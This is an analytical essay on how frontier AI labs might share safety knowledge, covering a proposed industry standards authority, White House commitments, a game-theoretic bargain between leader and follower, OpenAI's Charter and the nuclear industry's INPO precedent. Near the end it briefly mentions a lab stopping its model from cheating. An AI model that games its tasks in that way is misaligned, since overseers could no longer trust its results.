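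2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

Embedded evaluators would let a lab learn whether a competitor had kept its promises without learning how the competitor trains its models. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic committed to this step immediately and had begun working with evaluators by November. Anthropic cannot take the other two steps alone.

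In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and he questions whether the industry should police itself.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his view that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the work needs first-rate staff and a lot of computing power.

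By late September the companies had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had announced no launch by early December. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes its expected work as setting standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

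The Authority would also specify how labs should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* ("Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up an AI safety organisation, starting as early as the end of this year"). The working group had not settled whether the Authority should run tests itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some of this testing, but some members think it has too few resources.

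Under this plan, a lab would report accidents and submit its models for testing but keep its training methods secret. It is unclear whether other members would see the accident reports. The companies also have not said what the Authority could do to a lab that reported nothing.

The labs modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a government agency oversees its rules. US law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join FINRA, but no AI lab is yet required to join the Authority. The three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new controls. According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

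The Authority could favour its founders by deciding which models need testing and what the tests require. Suppose the tests and audits cost $10 million for each model. A company with annual revenue of $100 million would spend 10% of it on one model, while a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02%. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the Transformer paper and now runs Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to these companies writing them. He also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with those labs.

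Meta and many developers of open models would probably not face the first round of tests, so the cost is less of a worry for now. But they might have no say in standards that could apply to them later. The Authority's independence would also depend on whom it appoints. Paul Christiano, whom the working group has considered as a scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

The government has meanwhile sought promises from a wider group. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as part of a self-regulatory approach. Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* reports that the companies are due to hire outside auditors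 by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The commitment covers SpaceX, which is outside the Forum, as well as Meta. It lets auditors examine each lab but doesn't require the labs to share anything with each other.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would replace voluntary promises with a regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI. Labs could not opt out of the evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models.

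### Leading by example

A lab can also share safety methods without an agreement and hope that others follow. In his November essay, Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Competitors can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they hear about its other practices from recruits who choose Anthropic over them. He says this works best for the leading company, but admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

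Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, disputed this in a letter to his old colleagues. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he wrote that once you have alienated the people you hope to influence, it is "difficult to lead them by example". He thought labs needed communication, trust and shared standards. He also criticised Amodei for referring dismissively to a major safety disclosure by OpenAI, and said his earlier view of Sam Altman had been "far too cynical".

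Zarkesh credited Anthropic with doing useful research and attracting altruistic people. But he warned that working on frontier AI while being too adversarial toward competitors could in some circumstances make the field less safe. EconoTimes connects the warning to Anthropic's decision to restrict the use of Claude Fable 5 for developing frontier AI. Anthropic said it feared helping developers who lacked comparable safeguards.

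Neither man offers much evidence beyond his own experience. The spread of company safety policies gives Amodei some support. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were pressing companies for such policies at the same time, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not have been following Anthropic's example.

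A company can copy a published policy without trusting its author. Zarkesh's argument is more persuasive for knowledge that a lab would disclose only in confidence, such as a near miss or a failed safeguard. A lab has good reason to withhold such knowledge if it expects a rival to use the disclosure against it in public.

### Paying a follower with knowledge

A leader might share more if its rival gave up something valuable in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain between two states, in which the follower leaves the race to build a powerful form of AI and the leader gives it some other discoveries. Stafford and Trager based the idea on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power.

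In each round of the game, both sides decide whether to do research. Research costs money and may produce a discovery, but it can also cause an accident that harms both sides. At some point a discovery turns out to be the breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries that will take. The bargain works like this:

1. The leader does research and the follower does none.
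2. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, both return to the race for good.
4. When the leader reaches the breakthrough, it keeps that discovery to itself.

The leader is then certain to win, and the follower gets useful technology without paying for the research. There are also fewer accidents, because only one side experiments and it shares only what it has already tried.

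Paying the follower in money would be less reliable than sharing discoveries. If the leader paid a sum every year, the follower would eventually fall too far behind to threaten to rejoin the race, and the leader could stop paying. The follower would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the follower could take the money and keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to race again, which gives the leader a reason to keep to the deal.

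When the stakes are high, the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the leader has to be exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the follower prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the lead is three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing because the follower is unlikely to catch up.

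The leading American labs may be too close in capability for this arrangement to work. Jensen and colleagues say their result requires that competitors are not too close, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have had almost equal scores on general tests. A lab would also find it harder than a state to maintain a credible threat to resume research. In the model, a follower that has done no research for years can restart as productively as before. A real lab that stopped frontier research would soon lose many of its best researchers to competitors, and investors would have little reason to keep paying for its data centres. The leader could then stop sharing without much risk.

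Stafford and Trager found that the bargain can survive even when neither side can perfectly monitor the other for cheating. A follower could hide a small project, but a serious attempt to catch up would probably require visible hiring and purchases. The leader could also hide discoveries, but not easily if it wanted to sell products based on them.

The model also has only two players, so it leaves out the case where a third lab keeps racing while the follower stands aside. An agreement to give a competitor money or knowledge in exchange for leaving a market would also raise serious antitrust problems.

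### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Under its 2018 Charter, OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI first, and would help it instead. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

OpenAI would have had to judge whether the trigger had been met. A competitor's chance of success depends on research it keeps secret, and a competitor that wanted OpenAI to withdraw would have reason to exaggerate its progress. OpenAI could also decide that no rival was careful enough to deserve its help, and an outsider could hardly tell whether that judgement was honest or an excuse to keep competing.

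The promise would also cost OpenAI the most when it had to keep it. Suppose OpenAI believed it still had a 30 percent chance of winning a prize worth $1 trillion. Withdrawing would cost it an expected $300 billion, and employees and investors with shares would bear much of the loss. Stafford and Trager's bargain lets each side give up a little at a time and stop if the other cheats, but under the Charter, OpenAI would have given up its place in the race with no guarantee that the winner would share the benefits.

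Nobody outside OpenAI had an obvious way to enforce the promise, and the company was free to rewrite its principles, which it has since done. The promise would have been more believable as a contract with a named competitor that let an independent evaluator decide when the trigger had been met and set a penalty for refusing to comply. But such a contract would also have looked much more like an illegal agreement to restrict competition.

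### What nuclear operators have that labs lack

Claims Journal reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited the airline industry as a precedent for rivals helping each other with safety. The companies that run American nuclear power stations are another precedent, and they have to share more than most rivals do.

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, but noticed the problem in time. The lesson did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open there, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

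The US nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. Operators report equipment failures and mistakes to the institute, which passes the lessons on to the others. It also inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other power companies. The institute keeps its detailed findings and grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare.

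A company that ignores the institute can suffer for it. In his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how it repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner a severe report on its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. The commission's power to close plants made the institute's private criticism much harder to ignore.

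American reactors ran at about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 88 percent in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became far less common. It is hard to say how much sharing contributed, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and many owners later had stronger financial reasons to keep their plants running.

The table compares the operators' situation with that of the labs.

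| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Most had a local monopoly when they founded the institute | Sell similar products to the same customers |
| What a safety report gives away | Mainly how to run equipment that outside suppliers designed | Sometimes clues to how a lab built its model |
| Cost of another company's accident | Each owner must by law help pay for a major accident at any other plant | Depends on how customers and governments react |
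| Membership | Every operator of a commercial reactor | Some leading developers stay outside the Forum |
| Penalty for a poor record | Bad grades, higher insurance premiums and possible action by the regulator | No known penalty under the Forum's agreement |

When another plant has an accident, an owner's share of the bill can exceed $150 million for each reactor it runs. The operators' joint insurance company also requires them to belong to the institute and uses the institute's grades to help set premiums. An operator therefore loses money if it refuses to take part, and may lose more if others run their plants badly.

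From the 1990s several states allowed power companies to compete for customers, and the institute still carried on. But electricity is the same whoever generates it, so an operator that tells another how to maintain a pump will rarely lose a customer as a result. A lab that explains how it stopped its model from cheating, however, may help a competitor sell a better model.

Congress could place labs under some of the same arrangements as the operators by requiring every frontier developer to report accidents to a common body and to help pay for a disaster at another developer. A lab would still have to decide how much to reveal about the cause of an accident, because the explanation might show a competitor how it trains its models.
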